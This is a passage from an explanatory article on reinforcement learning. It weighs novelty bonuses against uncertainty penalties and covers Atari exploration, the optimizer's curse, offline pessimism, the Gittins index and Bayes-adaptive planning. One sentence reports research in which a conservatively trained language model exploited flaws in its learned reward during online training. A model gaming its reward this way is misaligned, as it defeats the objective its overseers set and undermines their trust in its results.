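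Mete and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play 100%, the average score rose from 97% to 153%. That average overstates how widely the method helps, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 percentage points of the gain, and the median run in Krull got worse. With 40 million samples, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 on Private Eye, where rewards are rare. On Montezuma's Revenge, it matched DreamerV3's score with fewer samples. The optimism has to be mild. The researchers used α = 0.0001, and α = 0.1 led to poor performance in a pole-balancing task with rare rewards.

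Agents can also make progress on these games without optimism or a novelty bonus. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent that learns how the parts of its world connect, then learns skills for traveling between them. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, it set the record on ten hard Atari games, with some of its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

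### Treasure and danger look equally new

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that such moments might be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus high. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits how the bonus works, because an agent that usually dies near a skull has rarely been next to one and survived.

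In one recorded episode, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy and picked up an object. A screen can be unfamiliar for good or bad reasons. In the signed rule, only the estimate can distinguish the two, and before the first visit it is based on little evidence. The last cell in the deep-sea example holds either treasure or a bomb. An optimistic agent goes there in either case, and after one visit it can use the result to decide whether to return.

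The bomb is acceptable in that example because the next episode starts afresh. Burda and colleagues relied on the same fact when they let the agent's expected bonuses continue past "game over". If those bonuses stopped at death, they argued, the agent would become too cautious to try a difficult jump toward a possible secret room, even though dying only means playing through the game again. Agents trained on bonuses alone did find more rooms this way, but the bonus gave them little reason to avoid death beyond the delay it caused.

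Mhammedi and Cohan handle danger separately from novelty. Their program discards any copy of the game that loses a life, however novel its screen, and uses RND's error only to choose among the remaining copies. In Pitfall! it also discards copies that lose points. The novelty measure can then stay simple, but someone has to specify in advance what counts as failure.

### Learning progress instead of maximal novelty

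Work on curiosity gives another reason not to seek the greatest possible novelty. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne traced curiosity to qualities such as novelty, surprise and complexity, which create uncertainty and raise arousal. He thought people prefer a moderate amount of these qualities, since too little is boring and too much is unpleasant.

Early curious agents earned rewards for surprising observations. Researchers including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer instead rewarded learning progress, which is how fast the agent's predictions improve. Schmidhuber later described this as compression. An agent that finds a pattern can store its history in a shorter form, and it is rewarded for how fast that history shrinks. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) concludes from this that interesting patterns are neither random nor trivial,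 and that what is interesting depends on what the agent can currently learn. People may work similarly. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), recent research suggests that how fast uncertainty falls motivates people more than the uncertainty itself.

In the formula, w stays positive but multiplies a different quantity:

score = estimate + w × recent fall in prediction error

Suppose an agent practices for an hour. Its error stays at 0.02 on a mastered puzzle and at 0.50 on TV static, but falls from 0.30 to 0.22 on a half-learned puzzle. A bonus for high error would send the agent to the static, while a bonus for reducing error would send it to the half-learned puzzle.

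If progress is greatest at intermediate novelty, the bonus can also be designed to rise and then fall as novelty increases. For example, if novelty u ranges from 0 to 1, the bonus u(1 − u) peaks at u = 0.5. Beyond that point, more novelty makes an option less attractive, even when nothing is dangerous.

This is consistent with the bandit argument. An extra trial shrinks 1/√n by about 0.053 for option B, which has 4 trials, but by only 0.0005 for option A, which has 100. The least familiar option therefore offers the most progress, rather than one of intermediate novelty. Intermediate novelty becomes best when some things are impossible to learn, or when the agent has to learn something easier first. An agent in a large world faces both problems, but the bandit's regret guarantee doesn't carry over to a bonus for learning progress, because predictions can improve in ways unrelated to reward.

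Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that a bonus can lead an agent away from useful information. In one example, an alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must commit either to an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or to a display that shows random digits and colors under rules it already knows. It will notice the alarm in both cases, so inspecting teaches it strictly more. Yet the agents that maximize a count-based bonus over 64 or more steps all choose the display, and so do those that maximize either of two kinds of prediction bonus. Some rewards for changes in belief also fail, because learning less in several stages can earn more than learning everything at once.

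### What the argument needs

The case for a bonus depends first on feedback that can correct the agent's optimism. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an agent may need a sensor or a human expert to see the reward. If the reward never becomes visible, the agent's estimate of it never falls and the agent keeps coming back. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with this by assuming the worst about rewards the agent has not observed. That alone would make the agent too cautious, so a separate exploration routine has it try to observe them first.

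The loss from each mistake must also be limited. The term K in the regret bound accounts for a loss of at most 1 on the first trial of each option. If the agent could lose 10,000 on one trial, that loss might exceed everything it could gain from what it learned afterward.

The agent must also be able to recover. In a bandit, a bad choice leaves the later options unchanged. In longer tasks, the guarantee for UCBVI assumes that each episode returns the agent to the start. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that similar guarantees hold without these resets if H is replaced with the world's diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps that the best route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest. If the agent can enter a state that it can never leave, the diameter is infinite and the guarantee provides no useful bound.

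Finally, the agent needs time to use what it learns. With 1,000 options and 100 rounds, it can't even try every option once. The bound is also uninformative here, because √(KT) is about 316 and the agent can lose at most 100.

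## Why a penalty works when the data are fixed

Suppose an analyst has to pick one of 100 options, all of which are truly worth 0. The analyst measures each option once, with a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 1. Because the options are all worth the same, the one that looks best is the one with the largest positive error. Its measured value will be about 2.5 on average, and all of that is error.

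The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for smaller sets of options. The winner is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten. The excess shrinks if the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit, but it shrinks slowly. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and still overrates the choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

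A choice can disappoint and still have been the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, shows that disappointment and bad choices need different corrections. If all the measurements are equally noisy, the option with the highest measurement is still the best guess, and subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change the choice.

The choice suffers when the agent knows some options much better than others. Add a familiar option to the 100 worthless ones. It is truly worth 1, and the agent has tried it 100 times and each of the others once. Its uncertainty, 1/√n, is 0.1, compared with 1 for the others. With the signed rule, the agent picks a worthless option this often:

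| Weight w | Chance of picking a worthless option |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% |
| −1 | 94% |
| −2 | 23% |
| −3 | 1% |

Online, further trials would soon expose the mistake, but with fixed data there are none.

### A good prior instead of a penalty

Smith and Winkler used Bayes' rule to combine each measurement with a prior, which is a belief about how the true values vary, held before seeing the measurements. Suppose the prior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the measurement error. Then the corrected estimate is half the measured value, so 2.5 becomes 1.25 and −2 becomes −1. Unlike a penalty, which lowers every uncertain score, this correction moves estimates toward the average and so raises the low ones. In the signed rule, it changes the estimate and leaves w at zero.

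If the prior is right, no further correction is needed. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulates 10,000 experiments with a correct prior and finds no bias in the estimates, even among the selected winners. But in an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

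The example with the familiar option shows how sensitive they can be. With the prior above, the luckiest worthless option gets a corrected estimate of 1.25 and still beats the familiar one, at 0.99. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates are 0.50 and 0.96, and the familiar option wins. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from, which is hard to answer for a neural network that assigns values to thousands of actions nobody has tried. A penalty requires only an interval around each estimate that is wide enough to contain the true value.

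### How the error grows along a path

When actions have later consequences, the error builds on itself. An offline agent usually works out the value of a recorded action like this:

new value = recorded reward + highest estimated value among the next actions

Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The dataset shows which state came next, but it may contain only one of the actions available there. For the rest, the agent relies on whatever values its network produces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the data contain nothing to correct such a value if it is too high. The update then selects the overestimate when it takes the maximum, and passes it back to the estimated value of the recorded action.

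Suppose every reward is 0 and each state offers ten actions whose estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated value of the last state is too high by 1.54 on average. The estimate for the state before it includes this excess and adds another 1.54. Over five states, the excess reaches 7.7.

Nikulin and colleagues list scores that show how much damage this can do. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for agents that collect their own data. On a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert, SAC without a penalty scored between −0.8 and 0.7 after training on recordings of experts controlling three simulated robots. On one of these robots, the half-cheetah, it scored 29.7 after training on recordings of random movements. The likely reason is that random movements cover a wider range of actions, which leaves fewer unrecorded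 actions for the agent to overvalue.

### One well-covered option is enough

The case for a penalty mirrors the case for a bonus. Suppose again that each option's true value lies within a distance c of its estimate. This time the agent chooses the option with the highest lower end. Then:

true value of chosen option ≥ its lower end ≥ lower end of best option ≥ true value of best option − 2c

The middle step follows from the rule for choosing. The other two follow from the intervals. No true value is below the lower end of its interval, and the best option's true value is at most 2c above its lower end, where c is half the width of that option's interval. The agent therefore loses at most 2c.

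The optimistic agent's limit was also 2c, but that c was for the chosen option, whose interval narrows only with new trials. The pessimistic agent's limit uses the best option's c, so it is small whenever the dataset covers that option well.

The argument also works with any other option in place of the best one. Suppose w is −4 and one good option has 1,600 trials, so its c is 0.10. The agent can do at most 0.20 worse than this option, however little it knows about the others. The agent therefore needs enough data on only one good option, a requirement that *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees need all-policy coverage, or enough data to judge every policy the agent might consider. Xiao and colleagues could not find the source of the inequality, so they think it was common knowledge among researchers before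 anyone wrote it down.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the result to an asymmetry between errors. Overestimating a single bad option can mislead the agent, while underestimating options does little harm as long as at least one good option keeps a fair score. They also argue that this asymmetry matters in most real tasks, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is too little data to judge most policies. An agent that takes the data at face value will probably overrate several policies and pick one of those, and since good policies are rare, its pick is likely to be bad.

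Their guarantee includes a setting α for the strength of the penalty, from 0 for none to 1 for the full half-width of the interval. If u is the uncertainty about the best policy and U is the largest uncertainty about any policy, then:

loss ≤ (1 + α)u + (1 − α)U

With u = 0.1 and U = 1, the limit is 1.10 without a penalty, 0.65 at half strength and 0.20 at full strength. Raising α never worsens the limit, because U is at least as large as u. Buckman and colleagues still say that the best setting generally lies between no penalty and full strength, which is compatible with the limit if the worst case it covers is rare.

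The same reasoning extends to long tasks. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that subtracts a penalty at every step of the Bellman equation and never lets a value fall below zero. The data it needs grow with the number of states multiplied by a coverage ratio. For each pair of a state and an action, divide how often the pair occurs under the best policy by how often it occurs in the data; the coverage ratio is the largest result. If a pair makes up 10% of what occurs under the best policy and 1% of the dataset, the ratio is at least 10. If that pair is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the algorithm has no useful guarantee.

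No algorithm can succeed with much less data in the worst case. Still, the amount required is modest compared with what it would take to learn how the whole environment works. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table giving the probability of each next state for every state and action has 10 million entries. Chi and colleagues note that the algorithm can find a good policy from far too few samples to estimate such a table reliably.

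### Taking the penalty off the next action

Rezaeifar and colleagues, who call their approach anti-exploration, explain why subtracting an exploration bonus from the reward does almost nothing, though it is the obvious way to make an agent cautious. The agent trains on recorded actions, which are familiar, so their penalty is close to zero. The harm comes from unrecorded actions in the next state. Their inflated values enter the training target through the maximum, and the penalty is never applied to them.

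Suppose a recorded action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two possible actions. One of them is in the data, with an estimated value of 5 and a penalty of 0.1. The other is not, and it has an estimated value of 9 and a penalty of 6. If the penalty for the first recorded action is also 0.1, its new value depends on where the agent subtracts:

| Where the penalty goes | Calculation | New value |
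|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 + 9 | 10 |
| On the recorded reward | 1 − 0.1 + 9 | 9.9 |
| On the value of the next action | 1 + (5 − 0.1) | 5.9 |

In the last row, the unrecorded action scores 9 − 6 = 3, so the maximum picks the recorded one. This is why the formula from Yang and colleagues subtracts the penalty from the next action's value.

If the agent could update every action in every state, both placements of the penalty would lead to the same policy. The penalty would lower the unrecorded action's reward, and therefore its value, before that action could be chosen as the maximum. A fixed dataset never allows that update because it contains no reward for the action. Rezaeifar and colleagues also subtract the penalty when the agent learns which action to take, so that the finished policy avoids unfamiliar actions too.

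Many other offline methods penalize the agent for straying from the recorded policy, which is the mix of actions that whoever produced the data tended to take in each state. These methods don't measure novelty, but Rezaeifar and colleagues showed that they are closely related to methods that do. One can turn any novelty measure into an imaginary policy that favors familiar actions, then penalize the agent for departing from it. As that policy concentrates on the most familiar action in each state, this penalty becomes the anti-exploration penalty.

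The approaches differ when an action is rare but the data still contain many examples of it. If a state appears 10,000 times in the records and people took some action there 1% of the time, the data contain 100 trials of that action. That may be enough to show that the action is excellent, but an agent that has to imitate the usual mix of actions will still avoid it. Buckman and colleagues proved that imitation methods may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a small amount of expert data is mixed with a lot of random behavior. Imitation gets worse as the share of random data grows, but an agent penalized for uncertainty can still find the expert's policy.

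Rezaeifar and colleagues measured novelty with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs reconstructs an action given the state, and its error tends to be large for actions unlike the recorded ones. On twelve datasets of simulated walking and running, their agent averaged 50.3. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 52.3, and plain imitation averaged 25.0. On twelve datasets with a simulated hand, the agent had the highest average, 42.6, compared with 40.3 for CQL. But on the hammer, door and ball-moving tasks, it scored about zero whenever the data came from human demonstrations or from a mix of demonstrations and imitations of them, as did most of the other methods.

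With a learned world model, the penalty can be subtracted from the reward. In MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, the agent practices inside a model trained on the fixed data. Each imagined step earns the predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty, so w is −λ. This works because the imagined steps include actions missing from the data, and the penalty for those is large.

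### Why random network distillation failed, then worked

RND did well as a bonus, so it seemed a natural choice for the penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried it before settling on the autoencoder. They found that RND's error on recorded actions hardly differed from its error on random actions, recorded actions with added noise, or recorded actions shuffled between states. They suggested that RND might suit images and small sets of actions better than a robot's continuous joint movements.

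Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 and got a very different result. Their version of RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. They found one difference in the earlier team's code, where the predictor had two layers fewer than the target network. A predictor that is too small may be unable to match the target even on familiar actions, and then everything looks somewhat novel. They could not be sure this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper did not list the settings behind its published results.

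Their agent still performed poorly with the working measure, so there had to be a second problem. An agent with continuous actions adjusts them in small steps, following the slope of the score, rather than comparing every option. The penalty therefore has to decrease toward familiar actions from wherever the agent currently is. To test whether it did, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates, which left the agent little to do except reduce the penalty. It should have ended up copying the recorded actions. But with the usual design, in which the target network receives the state and action side by side, the penalty stayed high and some agents drifted further from the recorded actions.

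The remedy was to change the target network so that the state scales and shifts the features the network computes from the action, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the slopes had been noisy except close to the right answer. After the change, they pointed to it from everywhere.

With this change, the RND agent averaged 85.2 on 18 walking and running datasets, compared with 73.6 for CQL and 16.2 for SAC without a penalty. A method that used up to 50 value networks also reached 85.2, but it required much more computation. On mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, the RND agent averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for the best method without an ensemble and 83.6 for the best with one. A penalty on continuous actions therefore has to give the agent a gradient it can follow as well as rank the actions correctly, so the dispute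 over RND was partly about the wrong property.

### Optimists do equally well in the worst case

The success of these agents doesn't prove that an agent should always be pessimistic when its data are fixed. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) comes close to that conclusion by proving that, for a class of problems with a linear structure, a pessimistic agent gets nearly as much out of a dataset as any agent could. Xiao and colleagues challenged the conclusion with a study of bandits, in which the agent has a fixed record of trials and makes one final choice.

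They proved that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal apart from logarithmic factors, so no rule has a much smaller loss on the problem that is worst for it. Options A and B from the start show why. Suppose A is worth exactly its average of 0.60, while B, with four trials, could be worth anything from 0 to 1. An optimist picks B and loses 0.60 if B is worthless, while a pessimist picks A and loses 0.40 if B is worth 1. Either way, the largest possible loss comes from uncertainty about the option with the least data, and changing the sign of w only changes which value of B causes that loss. In general, the worst loss is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried option.

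The rules behave very differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues simulated bandits with 100 options. The pessimist did best when the data collector mostly chose the best option, or the tenth best, and occasionally tried the others. The optimist did best when the collector had tried the bad options often and the good ones only a few times, because the agent then had enough data to rule out the bad options, and the bonus led it to the good ones.

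When there are many options, the data are more likely to favor the pessimist, because the optimist needs data on every option worse than the one it ought to pick, while the pessimist needs data on only one good option. Suppose that five of ten options, chosen at random, have plenty of data and the other five have one trial each. The probability that the pessimist has the better guarantee is at least 99.6%. With only two options, the odds are even. These figures compare guarantees, not actual losses, but the pessimist's share of wins in the simulations also quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

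Penalizing novelty usually works better on real datasets than it would on records of random choices. Doctors and drivers are trying to do well, so their records tend to cover good choices. If the data were a laboratory's archive of failed designs, however, an untried design might well be better than any recorded one.

Some online algorithms come close to the best achievable result on every individual bandit problem, but Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule can do so when the data are fixed. For any rule that does well on one problem, there is another on which its loss is far larger than that of the rule suited to that problem.

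To single out pessimism, they had to change the standard, dividing the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when you already know which option is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. But the division gives little weight to losses when the data cover the best option poorly, which is when pessimism fails. The result is better read as a description of when pessimism works well than as an independent argument for it, and the researchers present it that way. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) similarly allows that pessimism may have no special role in learning from fixed data, but finds it an effective way to compete with any policy the data cover well.

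The case for subtracting a novelty penalty therefore depends on the belief that the dataset covers a good policy, as well as on the lack of new data. It is much weaker when there is no reason to hold that belief.

### Too much pessimism

Even when a penalty is the right choice, it can be too large. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the performance of cautious methods depends heavily on the exact degree of caution, and that such methods can settle on very poor policies. An offline agent cannot safely tune this degree, because comparing settings properly would mean trying them out. Benchmark results can hide this difficulty. Rezaeifar and colleagues, for example, searched over 25 combinations of weights and kept the one that scored best on each family of tasks.

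The size of the penalty may matter less than how it varies between options. Subtracting 10 from every score, for example, is extremely pessimistic but changes no choice. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study a case where variation does harm, using a simulated arm that has to reach a target. Rotating the whole scene rotates the best movement and leaves its value unchanged. But if the dataset covers some directions better than others, the penalty gives equivalent movements different scores. They proved that a mild penalty that breaks the symmetry can generalize worse than an excessive one that respects it. The common remedy is to add rotated copies of the data before ordinary offline training. In their experiments, it worked better to train as usual without the copies, then require the policy to act consistently across rotations when deriving it from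 the learned values.

Caution on fixed data can also backfire when training later continues online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of conservatism and found that, during online training, the most conservative version did the most damage by exploiting flaws in its learned reward.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty and returned to the Bayesian approach. Their agent trains in an ensemble of world models, which represents a belief about what the real world might be like, and maximizes its average reward across them. They found that long imagined sequences can keep value estimates from inflating without a penalty. Like most such algorithms, theirs shrinks later rewards by a discount factor at each step. With a factor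 of 0.99, an inflated value at the end of a 5-step sequence keeps 95% of its weight, while one at the end of a 256-step sequence keeps 8%. In the longer sequence, most of the estimate therefore comes from the models' predicted rewards, which are less prone to inflation.

This method still uses uncertainty to end an imagined sequence when the models' predictions differ too much, so that their errors don't accumulate. Across 33 datasets, the agent was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behavior was poor, or mediocre but fairly varied. This fits the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, because poor recordings are least likely to cover a good policy.

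Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit that has two options. The data contain only the first, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's disagreement is roughly ten times as large for the second option as for the first. With a big enough penalty, the agent takes the first option in all 100 rounds after deployment, even if the second would give a reward of 1 every time. The agent without a penalty has trained in models where the second option is sometimes better and sometimes worse. It tries that option briefly and then settles on whichever gives more reward, so it loses a little when the second option is worse and gains a lot when it is much better. This strategy works only because the agent sees its rewards during deployment and has rounds left to use what it learns.

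## How the time left to use information changes the sign

In a simple case, one can calculate how many rounds must be left for such a trial to be worthwhile.

Take an agent that can choose a known option, which pays 0.6 a round, or an unknown one. The unknown option pays 0.9 every round with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.4 every round, and one trial reveals which. Its average is 0.45, so trying it costs 0.15 in the first round. If the trial pays 0.4, the agent goes back to the known option. If it pays 0.9, the agent stays and earns an extra 0.3 a round. That happens one time in ten, so the trial is worth 0.03 in each later round. With N rounds in total:

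net gain from trying = −0.15 + 0.03 × (N − 1)

On average, the trial breaks even with 6 rounds and yields a gain with 7 or more. With 100 rounds, the average gain is 2.82. Only the number of rounds differs between these cases, since the option and the agent's uncertainty about it stay the same.

The signed rule can reproduce these choices if w depends on the horizon. The agent's belief about the unknown option has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the option scores 0.45 + 0.15w and ties with the known one when w is 1. For other horizons, one can work out what the known option would have to pay for the trial to break even, and then which w gives the unknown option that score:

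| Rounds left | Known payoff at which trying breaks even | Matching w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 2.72 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Discounting later rewards works like shortening the horizon. If the rounds never end but each is worth only 5/6 as much as the one before, the trial just breaks even, as it did with six full rounds. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes the general point that a low discount factor doesn't justify much exploration. All this assumes that a bad trial loses only one round's reward. If a bad trial could end all later rewards, the potential loss would grow with the horizon too.

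### Planning over future beliefs

The benefit of the trial is the value of information, an idea that Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, trace to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on decision theory. They define it as how much more reward an ideal agent can expect from its current position given what it has learned than it could with its initial beliefs. Watching a noisy TV has no value in this sense, but searching an empty part of a maze does, because it leaves less to search.

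This differs from expected information gain, which measures the number of bits learned. In the example, the trial always resolves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but those bits are worthless in the last round. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly notes that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future rewards.

In Bayes-adaptive planning, an agent accounts for the value of information by treating its own beliefs as part of its situation. It starts with a prior over the worlds it might be in. For each action it considers, it works out what it might observe, how each observation would change its beliefs, and what it would then do.

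A coin game shows the steps. Coin A comes up heads 55% of the time. Coin B has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the agent earns 1 for each head. Coin B's expected payoff is 0.50, so with one flip left the agent picks A. With two flips left, the agent can see that after a head its estimate for B would rise to 2/3, and after a tail it would fall to 1/3. It would therefore stay with B after a head and switch to A after a tail:

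value of starting with B = 0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

Two flips of A are worth 1.10, so the agent starts with B. Its calculation includes no separate reward for novelty or uncertainty, since the value of each action already includes the benefit of learning from it.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms leave that benefit out, because they plan as though their beliefs will never change. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush costs 5, and the bush offers 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Moving to the bush and staying there whatever it offers is worth 280 on average, so an algorithm with fixed beliefs never leaves the weed. But trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth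 600.

In this account, a novelty bonus corrects for an algorithm's failure to consider its own future learning. Lidayan and colleagues also explain penalties as corrections, but for a different error. For example, a robot may start with estimates that are too high for risky positions, and a penalty for bending a joint too far corrects them. A bonus or penalty does harm when it doesn't match the error. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may do well somewhere dangerous but can end up staring at a wall in a safe world.

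A Bayes-adaptive agent doesn't always discover the best option. With a low enough discount factor, the caterpillar should stay on the weed and never find out about the bush. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that even the best such agent generally earns less than one that knows the world from the start. The Bayes-adaptive policy is optimal on average over the worlds in the prior, so how well it does depends on how good the prior is.

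### The Gittins index and the cost of exact planning

For one family of problems, John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an agent can do as well as possible by giving each option a number, calculated without looking at the other options, and always choosing the option with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the payoff a known alternative would need to have for the agent to be indifferent between it and the option. The middle column of the table above gives the same kind of index for a limited number of rounds.

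Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate the effect of remaining time with boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The agent has already found a prize of 10 and can keep only one prize in the end. If it can open just one more box, it should choose box 1, which adds 1.0 on average after the fee, compared with 0.6 for box 2. If it has time to open both, it should start with box 2, despite the lower average gain and rarer prize, because box 2 has the higher index (13, compared with 12 for box 1). Starting with box 2 is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1. If box 2 is empty, the agent can still try box 1, but if it finds 14 in box 1 first, a chance at 18 is no longer worth the fee.

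The result holds only when the options are independent and each changes only when the agent chooses it. In bandits, it also requires endless rounds and a constant discount factor. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that with a fixed number of rounds the index rule is generally no longer optimal, though it remains a good approximation. It is still optimal when there are two options and the agent knows the value of one, as in the break-even example. The index can also be slow to compute. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) says the fixed-horizon version takes far more computation than a simple confidence bound.

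Outside these cases, the agent has to plan over every belief it might later hold. With two slot machines that pay 1 or 0, each round can go four ways, so 10 rounds have about a million possible histories and 20 have about a trillion. For slot machines, the agent can track just the number of wins and losses on each machine, which leaves 1,771 possibilities after 20 rounds. Histories in larger worlds are rarely so easy to condense, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes*, exact planning is intractable even in tiny worlds, because the possible beliefs are continuous or unlimited in number and the agent has to average over all of them to predict each step.

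*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a planner that approximates Bayes-optimal behavior by simulating futures in worlds drawn from the agent's beliefs. The planner's choices provably approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. Schultheis and colleagues' agent plans whole sequences of actions for the information they would yield. On three standard control tasks, it learned an accurate model sooner than agents given bonuses for prediction error or information gain. But it collects information for its own sake, so someone would still have to decide how much that information is worth in reward.

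### Why the weight stops at zero

In the last round, the agent can't use anything it learns. If its estimates are sound and it cares only about average reward, it should pick the option with the highest estimate, however uncertain that option is, so the ideal w is zero.

Lattimore gives the general pattern for normally distributed beliefs and rewards. The index is the estimate plus a multiple w of its standard deviation, and with m rounds left:

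0 ≤ w ≤ √(2 log β), where β = m/(log m)^(3/2)

For m below 3, β equals m. The ceiling on w is 0 with one round left, about 2.2 with 100 and about 3.4 with 10,000. By contrast, the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) formula has no deadline, and its bonus for an untouched option keeps growing until the end.

A shorter horizon can therefore take away the reason for a bonus, but it can't supply a reason for a penalty. Going below zero requires something else, and there are several candidates:

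- The estimates of unfamiliar options may be too high, because of the optimizer's curse.
- Unfamiliar options may really be worse, as when competent people avoided them, and the estimates may not reflect that.
- The agent, or whoever uses it, may dislike risk. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent scores each option by its conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst part of the range of plausible values. If that part is the worst half and beliefs are normally distributed, w is −0.8.
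- A bad outcome may do lasting harm, or the reward may be wrong in new situations. Then a plain estimate leaves out a cost that tends to rise with novelty.
- Someone may want assurance that the agent won't do much worse than the policy already in use.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) proves that penalizing uncertainty can be the wrong choice for an agent that has a prior and fixed data and wants a limit on its regret that holds with high probability. Even in very simple problems, the penalty can make this limit worse, because an uncertain option the agent avoids may turn out to be very good.

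Suppose option A is worth exactly 0.50, while the belief about option B is normal with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20. With w = −1, B scores 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, so the agent picks A. It then has a 5% chance of missing out on more than 0.38. If it picked B instead, it would have a 5% chance of missing out on more than 0.28. The penalty protects against a low reward, since A always yields 0.50, but it increases the risk of missing out on a much better option. Someone who asks for caution has to say which of these risks they are worried about.

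### Starting with a dataset and then acting

Many agents start with a dataset and then collect their own data. For example, a company may have years of records from an old recommendation system when it switches to a new one. The arguments for pessimism apply on the first day, and those for optimism grow stronger the longer the new system runs.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) work out this transition for bandits in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. They compare UCB with its pessimistic counterpart, the lower confidence bound (LCB). Both rules start with the same data and update their intervals as new rewards arrive. They measure regret both against the best option and against the old policy that produced the data, which they treat as choosing each option as often as it appears in the data.

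Suppose there are K = 10 options and the dataset has m = 10,000 trials, of which 9,100 are of one option and 100 are of each of the others. Putting these numbers into Sentenac and colleagues' formulas, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, gives these worst-case regrets:

| Rounds T | UCB, against best option | LCB, against best option | UCB, against old policy | LCB, against old policy |
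|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 1,000 | 320 | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 19,000 |

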